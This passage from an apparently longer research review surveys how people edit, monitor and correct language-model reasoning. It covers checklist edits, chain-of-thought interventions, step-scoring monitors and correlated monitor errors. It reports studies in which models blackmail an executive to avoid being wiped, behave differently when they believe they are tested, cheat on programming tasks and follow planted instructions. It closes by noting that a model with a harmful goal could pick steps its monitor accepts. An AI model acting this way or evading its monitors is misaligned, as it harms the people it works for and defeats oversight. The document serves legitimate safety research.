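On three of the tasks, about a fifth of all cases passed the first test but failed the second. The drop on TabFact is smaller mainly because the answers rarely followed from the queries in the first place.

Larger models were not reliably better at following edits. Models seem to follow edits more when they need the intermediate step. Few models could grade the chemistry answers well with or without a checklist, and there the three largest models lost only 6 to 13 percentage points between the two measures. On the fact-checking task, by contrast, models judged 82% of claims correctly without a checklist, so they often didn't need one. The clearest case is predicting program output, where Qwen3-235B was right for 71% of the functions but followed an edited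 trace only 17% of the time. It probably worked out the answer from the code, which was still available to it, and ignored the edited trace.

Most models also followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, so it was easier to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. The difference was largest for grading and tables, and smallest for fact-checking. Part of the reason may be that corrections, by design, apply only to cases the model has already got wrong. These cases are likely to be harder, and the material that caused the first error is still there and can cause it again.

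These results may not hold in other settings. The experiment needed models whose text the researchers could rewrite freely, so it used open models well behind the strongest of 2026. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. Few real decisions follow from a checklist by a fixed rule, although such a rule should, if anything, make edits easier for a model to follow.

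### Three ways to make the edit count

The simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. Somov and colleagues told the model that somebody might have edited the intermediate step and that it should trust the step over the original material. A stronger version told it to do so even when the step contradicted common sense or its own knowledge of the world.

The stronger wording had inconsistent effects across models and tasks. F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking, while for Llama-3.1 8B it fell from 27% to 17% on grading and rose from 26% to 35% on fact-checking. Some larger models gained a good deal on fact-checking, such as Qwen-3 32B, which rose from 50% to 76%. Qwen3-235B dropped from 10% to 1%, but its accuracy also fell to zero, so it may have stopped producing usable answers. A company would have to test each wording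 on its own model and task.

The second remedy was to train two 8-billion-parameter models further on pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization. In each pair, the preferred answer follows the edited step and the other repeats the original answer. On grading, Qwen-3 8B improved from 52% to 73%, and both models improved on program output. On fact-checking, Qwen-3 8B became much more accurate (from 63% to 92%) and more consistent with its own checklists (from 72% to 93%), but F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%. A developer who measured only accuracy and consistency on this task would have concluded that the training had worked.

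The third remedy was to have an external program do the last computation. The model still writes the checklist, but then passes it to the program, which applies the rule C and outputs the answer. The gap between the two measures then fell below 3 percentage points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were mostly very small models, which had trouble writing a correct tool call. On grading, for example, Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points.

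The tool helps most because it prevents the model from answering directly from the original material. Instructions and training are meant to make the model prefer the checklist, but it can still answer from that material. With the tool, the model can influence the answer only through what it passes to the program, much as a concept bottleneck model can use its input only through the named concepts. The model could in principle pass on a different checklist from the one it received, but copying is easier.

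The tool also prevents failures in which a model tries to follow the checklist but miscounts. Somov and colleagues think much of the gap came from such difficulties. For program output, they instead favor the explanation that capable models were bypassing the trace, because those models improved most once they had to hand the trace over. The experiment can't show how much each cause contributed, since the tool removes both at once.

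According to the paper's appendix, the tool lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on tables, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on program output, compared with letting the model finish the job. It made almost no difference on grading. Accuracy probably fell because the model's own answer was often better than its intermediate step implied, while the program uses the step exactly as written. The invoice company would face the same tradeoff. If ordinary code pays whatever amount the record contains, it will pay a misread amount that the clerk overlooks just as surely as a corrected one.

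### How reasoning models respond to altered text

Models that reason at length before answering pose a different problem, because they can detect an edit and reject it in later steps. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open models. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved correctly on its own. They cut off each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one change, and had the same model continue.

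They made seven kinds of change:

| Change | Intended effect |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | Harmless |
| Reword all the reasoning so far | Harmless |
| Scatter random characters through the latest step | Noise |
| Replace the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia | Noise |
| Add a plausible but wrong step | Misleading |
| Add an invented mathematical fact | Misleading |
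| Replace the latest step with the start of reasoning about another topic | Misleading |

The researchers sampled eight continuations of each altered chain and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. By this standard, the models almost always recovered from every type of change. Early changes harmed performance more than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. In another test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63% to 46%.

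The models usually recovered by expressing doubt. In one problem about a two-digit number, the researchers inserted a passage on the American government's power to end slavery. The model wrote that this was about the Civil War and went back to the number. An automated classifier labeled about 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning as expressing doubt about what came before. That share rose sharply right after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

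Rewording was the exception, lowering the share of doubting sentences to under 8%, apparently because the rewritten text sounded more confident and the models continued in the same tone. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any of the other six changes, even though it was meant to preserve the meaning and another model judged 92% to 98% of the reworded chains equivalent to the originals. It shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models by 22% to 62%. An overseer who tidies up a model's reasoning for the record and then lets the model continue from that version may therefore make it less likely to catch its own mistakes.

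Adding the word "Wait" after a change gives some evidence that doubt helps cause recovery. On the logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points when the change was an early switch to an unrelated topic. For the other changes, the gain was about three points at most, but in most of those cases the recovery rate had little room to rise.

Recovery takes extra computing time. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote between 9% and 32% more text than they had originally. After the Wikipedia paragraph, the increase ranged from 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote several times as much after every kind of change, including the harmless ones.

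### When recovery undoes a correction

Most of this is good news when the altered text is an error, but less so when it is the clerk's correction. If the clerk inserts "the amount is $4,800" into the invoice agent's reasoning, nothing about the sentence distinguishes it from the invented facts in the experiment. A model that checks surprising statements against the problem will reread the scan, get $48,000 again, and reject the correction as it would a false statement.

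The experiment by von Recum and colleagues can't show how often this would happen, because it used only problems that the models could already solve. When a model returned to its own conclusion, it was returning to the right answer. In a side experiment that does bear on the question, they altered chains that one model had begun and had a different model finish them. Continuing a chain begun by the much stronger QwQ-32B hardly helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 65% for its own chains.

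*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tests how well models recover from bad interventions and make use of good ones. To test recovery, Li and Goyal interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a stretch of the same model's reasoning about a different question. To test the use of good interventions, they took problems that a model could solve at most once in eight attempts and started it off with the first part of a correct solution by a stronger model.

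Recovery was less dependable than in the other study. On problems that all 15 open models could otherwise solve, they recovered an average of 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. Recovery also had little to do with general ability. In mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at solving the problems alone, recovered only 33.4%.

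The size of the interruption may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a chain of thought, written in the model's own style, while von Recum and colleagues mostly changed a single step. Li and Goyal also sometimes placed the interruption at the beginning, before the model had restated the question, and this did the most harm. When they left the model's first paragraph in place, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Restating the task seems to help a model return to it after an interruption.

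Good guidance had surprisingly little effect in mathematics. Li and Goyal gave partial solutions to the ten models that still had enough unsolved mathematics problems. On the shared problems, which none of the ten could reliably solve alone, no model got more than 9.2% right with help. Models got between 20% and 35% right on their own lists of hard problems, partly because an average of 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the answer. Even then, models sometimes rejected the answer and continued with incorrect reasoning. Guidance worked better in programming, where success rates on the shared problems ranged from 21% to 47%.

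An overseer would like a model to resist bad edits and accept good ones, and these results suggest that current training does not produce both abilities on its own. Training can affect both, however. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions from different teachers and found that the students of teachers that were weak at recovery were also weak at it, even though the solutions contained no errors. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers to problems it tries, then raised recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points and the use of guidance by about 8 points.

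In principle, a model could treat an overseer's text differently from its own, because its internal values contain some information about which is which. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these values in several models to distinguish altered from unaltered reasoning, with up to 99.6% accuracy for reworded reasoning. This does not prove that the models use the information, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a model will treat an edit as its own reasoning.

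### Removing an idea instead of a sentence

Deleting a sentence has a similar weakness, since the model may write it again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed measures that account for this and applied them to a test scenario from Anthropic in which a model called Alex manages a company's email. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at five o'clock, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled the rest of the reasoning 100 times from each sentence.

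Their basic measure of a sentence's importance compares two sets of outcomes. One comes from continuations that keep the sentence S, and the other from continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place:

importance(S) = D( P without S ‖ P with S ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes a, such as blackmail, a professional appeal or acceptance. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if each outcome has the same probability in both distributions, and grows as the distributions differ more.

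Suppose the invoice agent writes "this account is new" and then holds the cleaning firm's payment in 80% of continuations (these numbers are invented). If it holds the payment in only 50% of continuations without that sentence, the sentence's importance is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If it still holds the payment in 78% of continuations without it, the importance is about 0.001.

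This measure underrates ideas that the model repeats after a sentence is removed. If the agent drops the sentence but writes two lines later that it has never seen this account before, the outcome will hardly change, though the idea may be decisive. Macar and colleagues also measure resilience. They remove the sentence, let the model continue, and look for the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If that sentence is similar enough to the original, they resample again from that point. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the idea survives. A stricter version of importance, called importance++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returned.

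By the basic measure, every kind of sentence in the blackmail chains looked about equally important, but the stricter measure separated them. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them changed almost nothing, with scores of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more and were harder to remove. An overseer who deleted the most alarming sentence would therefore probably have had little effect on the outcome. Macar and colleagues call this a null result about the text, since it leaves open what happens inside the model.

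An influence on a model's answer can be spread across its chain of thought, so that deleting any single sentence won't remove it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favored answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, started its reasoning with the opening sentences of each chain, and let it finish. As they included more sentences, the model chose the hinted answer more often, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had biased many small choices along the way, including whether to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

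Reasoning text can therefore mediate a decision without honestly explaining it. The researchers found the same when a model decided whether to interview job candidates with identical résumés but different names. Models in such tests almost never mention ethnicity or gender. Yet in a statistical analysis, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the difference in decisions between candidates with names typical of Black women and those with names typical of White men. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Editing those sentences might well change the decision, but an editor would first have to find out which ones matter. For one résumé, the remark that "the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points.

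### Resampled text and inserted text

An overseer can edit a step in two ways. An on-policy edit uses a replacement that the model could plausibly have written at that point. In practice, the overseer samples from the model until it produces something suitable. An off-policy edit inserts text from elsewhere, such as a sentence the overseer wrote. Experiments on these methods have produced conflicting results.

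Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. Some were off-policy, meaning they were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models used blackmail, while the on-policy ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. Off-policy sentences still had smaller effects when they were chosen by how probable they were under the model.

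The immediate reactions were less one-sided. The researchers also looked at the text just before and after each insertion, to see whether the model had ignored the new sentence or changed its plan:

| Scenario | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
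| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but not always for the better. In one example, the inserted sentence was a question about whether this was really the right approach, and the model stopped considering the passcode needed for the shutdown and began considering ways to use Kyle's affair against him. In mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences much less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. This fits the invoice case, since "$4,800" means the same thing wherever it appears, while "think about the consequences" could lead to many different plans.

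Other researchers later compared editing methods on DeepSeek R1 and two other reasoning models, and found that inserting prepared text worked better than resampling. Their simplest method inserted a prepared sentence at random points in the chain of thought, about once in every tenth of its length. This reduced blackmail more than resampling did, and was better at stopping a model from behaving differently when it believed it was being tested. A more targeted method, which replaced particular phrases with prepared text, was best at preventing cheating on programming tasks. Resampling did not improve the results in any of these settings, even when the researchers allowed more of it.

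For blackmail, the choice of model and the outcome measure probably don't explain the conflict, because both groups used a version of DeepSeek R1 and counted how often the final response was blackmail. But they resampled in quite different ways. Macar and colleagues searched the model's possible next sentences for one with a particular new meaning, such as an ethical objection, and judged meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. The later group looked for words such as "leverage" and "pressure," and had the model rewrite the passage until those words were gone, even if the new passage described the same plan in other words.

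The poor results for this kind of resampling are expected given the resilience measure. Plans survive the removal of a sentence, so they can also return after a few words are filtered out. Steering by resampling seems to require choosing what the model thinks next, not just preventing it from using certain words.

The two groups also inserted different text. Macar and colleagues tested one sentence at a time, and many of their handwritten sentences were vague, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A model can easily ignore a single vague remark. The later group repeated its text throughout the reasoning, and some of that text stated the desired conclusion outright, for example that the model was clearly not in a test. Repetition makes it harder for the model to return to its original plan.

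On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible. A single edit works better if it fits the model's own reasoning, but a sentence that doesn't fit can still work if it is explicit and repeated. A direct test would give both methods the same intended meaning and the same number of edits, and neither group ran one.

Macar and colleagues consider their form of resampling too computationally intensive for supervising a model in real time and better suited to studying it afterward. Random insertion takes almost no extra computation, and no one has to recognize a bad thought. However, it inserts the same advice into every chain of thought, so it works for a general reminder to check new bank accounts but not for telling the agent that this particular invoice is for $4,800.

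## Automated monitors that correct reasoning as it is written

Unlike random insertion, an automated monitor checks the reasoning first and intervenes only where a step looks wrong, so its correction can address that problem. The monitor has to recognize bad steps for this to work, and it does harm if it keeps interrupting good ones.

### The monitor loop

Most of these systems run some version of the following loop:

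```
retries = 0
while the task is unfinished:
    step  = model writes the next step
    score = monitor reads the task, the earlier steps and this step
    if score is good enough:
        keep the step; retries = 0                      # accept
    else if retries < limit:
        retries = retries + 1
        discard the step and try again                  # resample
        or add a comment for the model to read          # insert
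    else if a safe ending is available:
        write that ending in place of the model's own   # take over
    else:
        halt and call a person                          # stop
```

The monitor can return more than a score. In *SAFE* (2026), a system for answering questions that require several pieces of evidence, the monitor returns a verdict, a diagnosis and guidance for fixing the problem. The model then revises the step before continuing. For the print shop's invoice, the diagnosis might be that $48,000 is ten times the shop's usual bill, and the guidance might be to read the scan again.

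The possible responses differ in cost and in how they can go wrong:

| Response | Added computation and delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | One check | A bad step gets through |
| Resample | The discarded step, a new one and another check | The same mistake returns |
| Insert a correction | A few tokens, plus whatever the model writes in reply | The model rejects the correction |
| Take over | Very little, and often a saving, since the reasoning ends early | The model can't recover if the monitor was wrong |
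| Stop | No computation, but a person's time | Work is left unfinished for no reason |

How much a monitor slows a model depends mostly on whether the model waits for each check. Suppose, for illustration, that the model takes two seconds to write a step and the monitor takes half a second to check it. If the model waits, 200 steps take 500 seconds instead of 400. If it writes the next step while the monitor checks the last one, they take 400.5 seconds. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that runs in parallel this way and adds a delay no longer than the time it takes to write one step.

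Running the monitor in parallel saves time but not computation. If a model writes 200 steps of 50 tokens each, a monitor that rereads all the earlier steps at each check reads about a million tokens to supervise 10,000. Software can reuse much of that work from one check to the next, or show the monitor only the most recent text.

Checking in parallel also means the model may have continued past a mistake by the time the monitor finds it. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) handles this by rolling back. At regular intervals, the system starts a second copy of the model from the same text and prompts it to report the current state of the reasoning, such as the moves made so far in a maze. Ordinary code then checks the report against the rules. If it finds a violation, the system discards everything the original model has written since the copy was started and resumes with an explanation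 of the error. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

Bhat and colleagues make an exception for tool calls that change something outside the model, which have to wait for the check. The invoice agent could keep reasoning about the cleaning firm's new account while a check was running, but it couldn't send the payment.

### Inserting prepared text

The simplest monitors look for particular words. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (Wu et al., 2025) defines an intervention as a function that takes the task and the reasoning so far and returns either nothing or a replacement for that reasoning. The basic version has a list of trigger strings, such as "wait" or the marker that opens the reasoning. When the latest text ends with one of them, the system adds a prepared sentence and the model continues from there.

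Most of the experiments used the opening marker as the trigger, so the model's reasoning began with an inserted sentence. For a request to avoid commas, the sentence was "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." On 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, inserting such sentences raised the share of fully correct responses by 3 to 7 percentage points in four open models.

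In another test, closer to the fraudulent email, the researchers hid an unrelated instruction in the material a model was working on and measured how often the model ignored it. R1-Qwen-32B did so 35% of the time. Inserting a sentence about following only the instructions in the task raised this to 50%, and adding a reminder to the prompt as well raised it to 66%. This is a large improvement for so little added text, but a company could not rely on the method alone, since the model still failed to ignore about a third of the planted instructions.

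The method had its largest effect on harmful requests. The R1 models refused fewer than 20% of them, and beginning the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests. A longer, more detailed safety text increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

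Insertions in the middle or near the end of the reasoning worked less well than those at the start. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. This fits von Recum and colleagues' earlier finding that early changes to a chain of thought do more damage than late ones. It is also a problem for monitors in general, because a monitor can respond to a mistake only after the model has made it, and by then inserted text may have lost some of its influence.

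Wu and colleagues also had a second language model read and revise the reasoning as it developed. This sometimes worked better than the prepared sentences, but they thought the extra computation might make it impractical.

### A fast model that watches a slower one

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reduces that overhead by using a monitor that writes no text. The monitor, a commercial model called Jev, takes a passage and a statement about it and returns the probability that the statement is true. After every 256 tokens of reasoning, the system waits for the end of the line, pauses the reasoning model and runs Jev on the text so far.

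The statements describe behavior that anyone could see in the text, such as having reached an answer and continuing to check it without any specific concern. The system adds up the evidence from successive checks, where p is the probability that Jev returns:

S ← max(0, S + ln[p / (1 − p)])

S rises when the probability is above 0.5 and falls when it is below 0.5, but never drops below zero. When S first rises above zero, the system inserts a reminder for the model to consider whether what it is doing is useful, and resets S to zero. If the behavior continues and S reaches a threshold h, the system ends the reasoning and has the model give its answer. If the problem lacks necessary information, the system instead writes a refusal and leaves only the explanation to the model.

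One example problem was to find the value of a fraction whose denominator, 3 + 6 + 9 + …, had no last term. Qwen3-8B identified the gap at once, but without SOMA it assumed a last term and answered 2/3 after 6,148 tokens. With SOMA, the first check returned a probability of 0.63, so S became 0.53 and the system inserted the reminder. The next three checks returned 0.85, 0.88 and 0.94, which raised S to 1.73, 3.73 and 6.48. S had then passed the threshold of 4, so the system took over, and the model had finished explaining its refusal by token 1,392.

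Qian and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters each:

| | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B with SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, overthinking test | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Tokens, overthinking test | 4,232 | 36% fewer | 3,386 | 16% fewer |
| Refused unanswerable questions | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
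| Refused answerable questions | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

The takeovers caused most of the increase in refusals on unanswerable questions. In a smaller test with reminders alone, the refusal rate rose only from 72% to 74% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 36% to 32% for the other model. After a reminder, the models often rechecked the problem and then went back to guessing.

The trade-off in the last two rows is more worthwhile when unanswerable questions are common. They made up half of the test. If they made up 5% of 1,000 questions and the rates for Qwen3-8B stayed the same, SOMA would add about 8 correct refusals and 53 needless ones. An invoice company with mostly legible scans would be in a similar position.

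More frequent checks catch problems sooner. Halving the interval to 128 tokens raised the saving on overthinking from 42% to 48% for Qwen3-8B in the smaller test, but required 1.5 to 2 times as many calls to Jev. The token counts do not include Jev's own computation, and Qian and colleagues did not measure delay.

A takeover can also preserve a mistake. In one problem, the right answer was 243/625, but the model made an arithmetic slip and got 81/625. It had started to recheck this when the monitor ended the reasoning because it saw a finished answer and no stated concern. In the same run without the takeover, the model found the slip and gave the right answer. The monitor had described the text correctly, since its statement didn't cover whether the answer was right.

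### Cues that a model learns to write

Monitoring would be easier if the model signaled what it was about to do. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) train models to write special markers, called cues, just before certain behaviors. An answer cue comes before the model's current best answer and should appear whenever that answer changes. A continue cue or a stop cue then follows, depending on whether the model will reason further. An overseer can also insert one of these cues to trigger the corresponding behavior.

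To create the training examples, the researchers interrupted existing chains of thought after every step and made the model answer immediately. They then inserted these answers, with the cues, wherever the answer had changed. Training on the results did not reduce performance in any of three domains. To test control, they swapped continue and stop cues at 200 points for each model and domain, and measured how often the model did what the new cue called for:

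| Domain | Continued when told to (Qwen3-8B / GLM-Z1-9B) | Stopped when told to (Qwen3-8B / GLM-Z1-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 31% / 34% | 100% / 100% |
| Text game about cooking | 84% / 76% | 55% / 64% |
| Grid world with hazards | 97% / 87% | 100% / 98% |

In mathematics, the models always stopped when told to but usually didn't continue when told to. When Qwen3-8B continued, it never changed its answer. A monitor could therefore use the cues to cut off a long calculation, but not to get a confident model to reconsider, as a clerk who noticed a wrong amount would want.

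The answer cue gives a monitor useful information even if nobody forces the model to do anything. Cui and colleagues trained a small monitor only on the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them. It learned to detect when further reasoning was pointless, and cut up to half of the model's wasted tokens.

Another experiment was meant to prevent unsafe moves in a grid world, where an agent has to reach objects while avoiding hazards such as lava. A language model trained to classify reasoning as leading to a safe or unsafe move had a best F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of only 66%, and it scored 49% without cues. A monitor made of simple rules, derived from what had happened after earlier moves, scored 99.5%.

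The researchers then had the rule-based monitor check every move that appeared after an answer cue and store the latest safe one. If the model's final choice was unsafe, the system used the stored move instead, or did nothing if there was none. More than 80% of the chains that ended in an unsafe move had contained a safe one, and the agent's success rate rose from 46% to 96%. The improvement came mostly from combining readable candidate moves with a nearly perfect judge, and few real tasks provide both.

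### Scoring each step

A process reward model is trained to judge the individual steps of a solution. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) made the idea widely known by using such a model to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems. The model can also score steps during the reasoning. The system generates several candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the best score and drops the others, so it spends no further computation on them.

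Researchers usually test these scorers on finding the first error, because the correctness of later steps is hard to define once they build on a false one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole solution up to a given step as correct or incorrect. Once a solution contains an error, it is labeled incorrect however it continues.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well scorers find the first error outside mathematics, using 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Each scorer's result is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For example, a scorer that finds the first error in half of the flawed solutions and marks 90% of the correct ones as error-free would get 64.

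| Scorer | Mathematics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model overall | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, trained on subjects beyond mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, with extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

General language models have overtaken the specialized scorers, and newer models are probably better still. But all of them did much worse outside mathematics, the source of most of the scorers' training data.

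The two kinds of scorer also make different mistakes. The four best process reward models missed the first error in 53% of flawed solutions and flagged an earlier, correct step in 23%. The four best language models missed the first error in 27% and flagged an earlier, correct step in 29%. GPT-5.5 flagged a correct step too early in 42% of flawed solutions.

One reason for these mistakes is that reasoning models try out ideas and then correct them, so a step can look wrong when judged without the steps that follow. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a scorer without access to later steps located the first error correctly in only 49% of cases and flagged the wrong step in 38%. Giving the scorer the rest of the solution reduced that 38% to 16%.

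Later steps don't exist yet during generation, so Zhang and colleagues had the model complete a whole solution from each of eight candidate steps before scoring the steps. This used 72% more tokens and took 42% longer than scoring the steps alone. On six sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 41.0% with one attempt and 48.0% with a majority vote among eight. Guided search without looking ahead scored 48.6%, hardly better than voting, while looking ahead raised the score to 55.0%.

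Looking ahead is also harder for an agent because completing a candidate may involve real actions. The invoice agent can't send a payment to see how the run turns out, so it would need a simulated bank. In recorded agent runs, the larger version of GPRM found the earliest error 54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested it as a monitor inside a running agent.

### What small error rates add up to

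Error rates that seem low for one step can be high for a whole run. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 1% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one needless stop in 200 good steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

To reduce this to 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

Another solution is to limit false alarms over the whole run. *E-valuator* (2025) combines the scores so far into a running measure and raises an alarm when that measure passes a threshold. The threshold limits the share of successful runs that ever set off an alarm, however many steps they have. SOMA's running total has a similar purpose, although its threshold comes from trial runs. A single disastrous step may get through while evidence builds up.

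Misses matter as well. Let b be the share of candidate steps that are bad, m the share of bad steps that the monitor misses, and f the share of good steps that it rejects. If 10% of candidates are bad and the monitor misses 20% of those and rejects 5% of good ones, the share of accepted steps that are bad is

bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)] = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855) ≈ 2.3%

Good monitors achieve rates close to these. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-flash without extended reasoning missed the first error in 24% of flawed solutions and flagged a correct step before that error in another 24%. If about six correct steps typically come before the first error, the second figure implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 4.5% per step.

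The monitor in this example reduces the share of bad steps from 10% to 2.3%. It rejects 12.5% of candidates, about a third of which are good, so the model writes only 1.14 candidates on average for each accepted step. The chance of at least one bad step falls from 88% to 37% in a run of 20 steps, but it is still 99% in a run of 200.

This calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 10% chance of being bad. If the print shop's scan is so poor that the model reads $48,000 every time, resampling only gives the monitor more chances to miss the error. If the monitor has an independent 20% chance of missing it on each attempt, the wrong amount has a 67% chance of being accepted within five attempts. Limiting retries therefore reduces this risk as well as saving computation.

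### Why a second check adds less than it should

If two monitors each miss 20% of bad steps and their misses are independent, only 4% of bad steps get past both. When a step has to pass both, the share of accepted steps that are bad falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. If both monitors miss exactly the same steps, the second catches nothing that the first missed.

Language models lie between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

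k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1/φ, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

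If the two monitors had the same correlation in their errors, they would both miss 0.2² + 0.391 · 0.2 · 0.8, or about 10% of bad steps, rather than 4%. About 1.2% of accepted steps would then be bad. The second monitor would catch about half of the bad steps the first one missed, instead of four fifths. Kohli's models judged short sentences, so the correlation for monitors of reasoning could be higher or lower.

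Using better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. An agent and a monitor that run on the same developer's models will therefore probably make some of the same mistakes. If both misread the scan as $48,000, their agreement is no evidence that the amount is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction to detect, and looks for signs of the error in the models' internal values instead.

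A single monitor's errors can also be correlated from one attempt to the next. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found this correlation in programs that grade several attempts at the same problem, and notes that adding more graders to a vote does not remove it. If the monitor checking the print shop's invoice were perfectly consistent, it would either reject $48,000 on every attempt or accept it on the first, so retries would not raise the chance of a miss from 20% to 67%. Running the same monitor again on an accepted amount would not reduce the chance either.

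A different kind of check is more likely to fail independently. For example, code that compares the amount with the supplier's last ten invoices doesn't read the scan, so a smudge that both models misread doesn't affect it.

### Correcting errors and correcting aims

These calculations require the monitor's error rate, which developers can measure only by comparing its output with correct answers. Qian and colleagues used 200 questions of known status for each kind of problem to choose SOMA's thresholds. An invoice company could do the same for amounts by having clerks read a few hundred scans.

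Even for reasoning, an answer key can be hard to produce. Sun and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the first error in each solution and reconsider when they disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly because the annotators could not reach a majority decision or had approved reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

An agent can get its facts right and still pursue the wrong aim. Suppose the invoice agent delays payments to small suppliers to improve the company's month-end cash balance. Its dates and sums may all be correct, and no document shows whether the company would approve of the delays. A monitor could flag them only if someone had already decided whether they were acceptable and written the decision down.

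Rules can settle some of these questions in advance. Bhat and colleagues have a language model turn a written policy into code that checks the reasoning and tool calls. In a test based on a telephone company's customer service, this raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B completed from 32% to 87%. But they acknowledge that instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" are much harder to check reliably. A language model can judge whether a step follows such an instruction, but people can't measure how many violations it misses unless they agree on what the instruction requires.

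Developers can construct cases in which the right judgment is clear, as with the harmful and harmless requests used by Wu and colleagues, but the results apply only to the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to include. The results may also be too optimistic. Unlike a model that makes an arithmetic slip, a capable model with a harmful goal could choose steps that the monitor is likely to accept, especially if it was trained to score well with that monitor.

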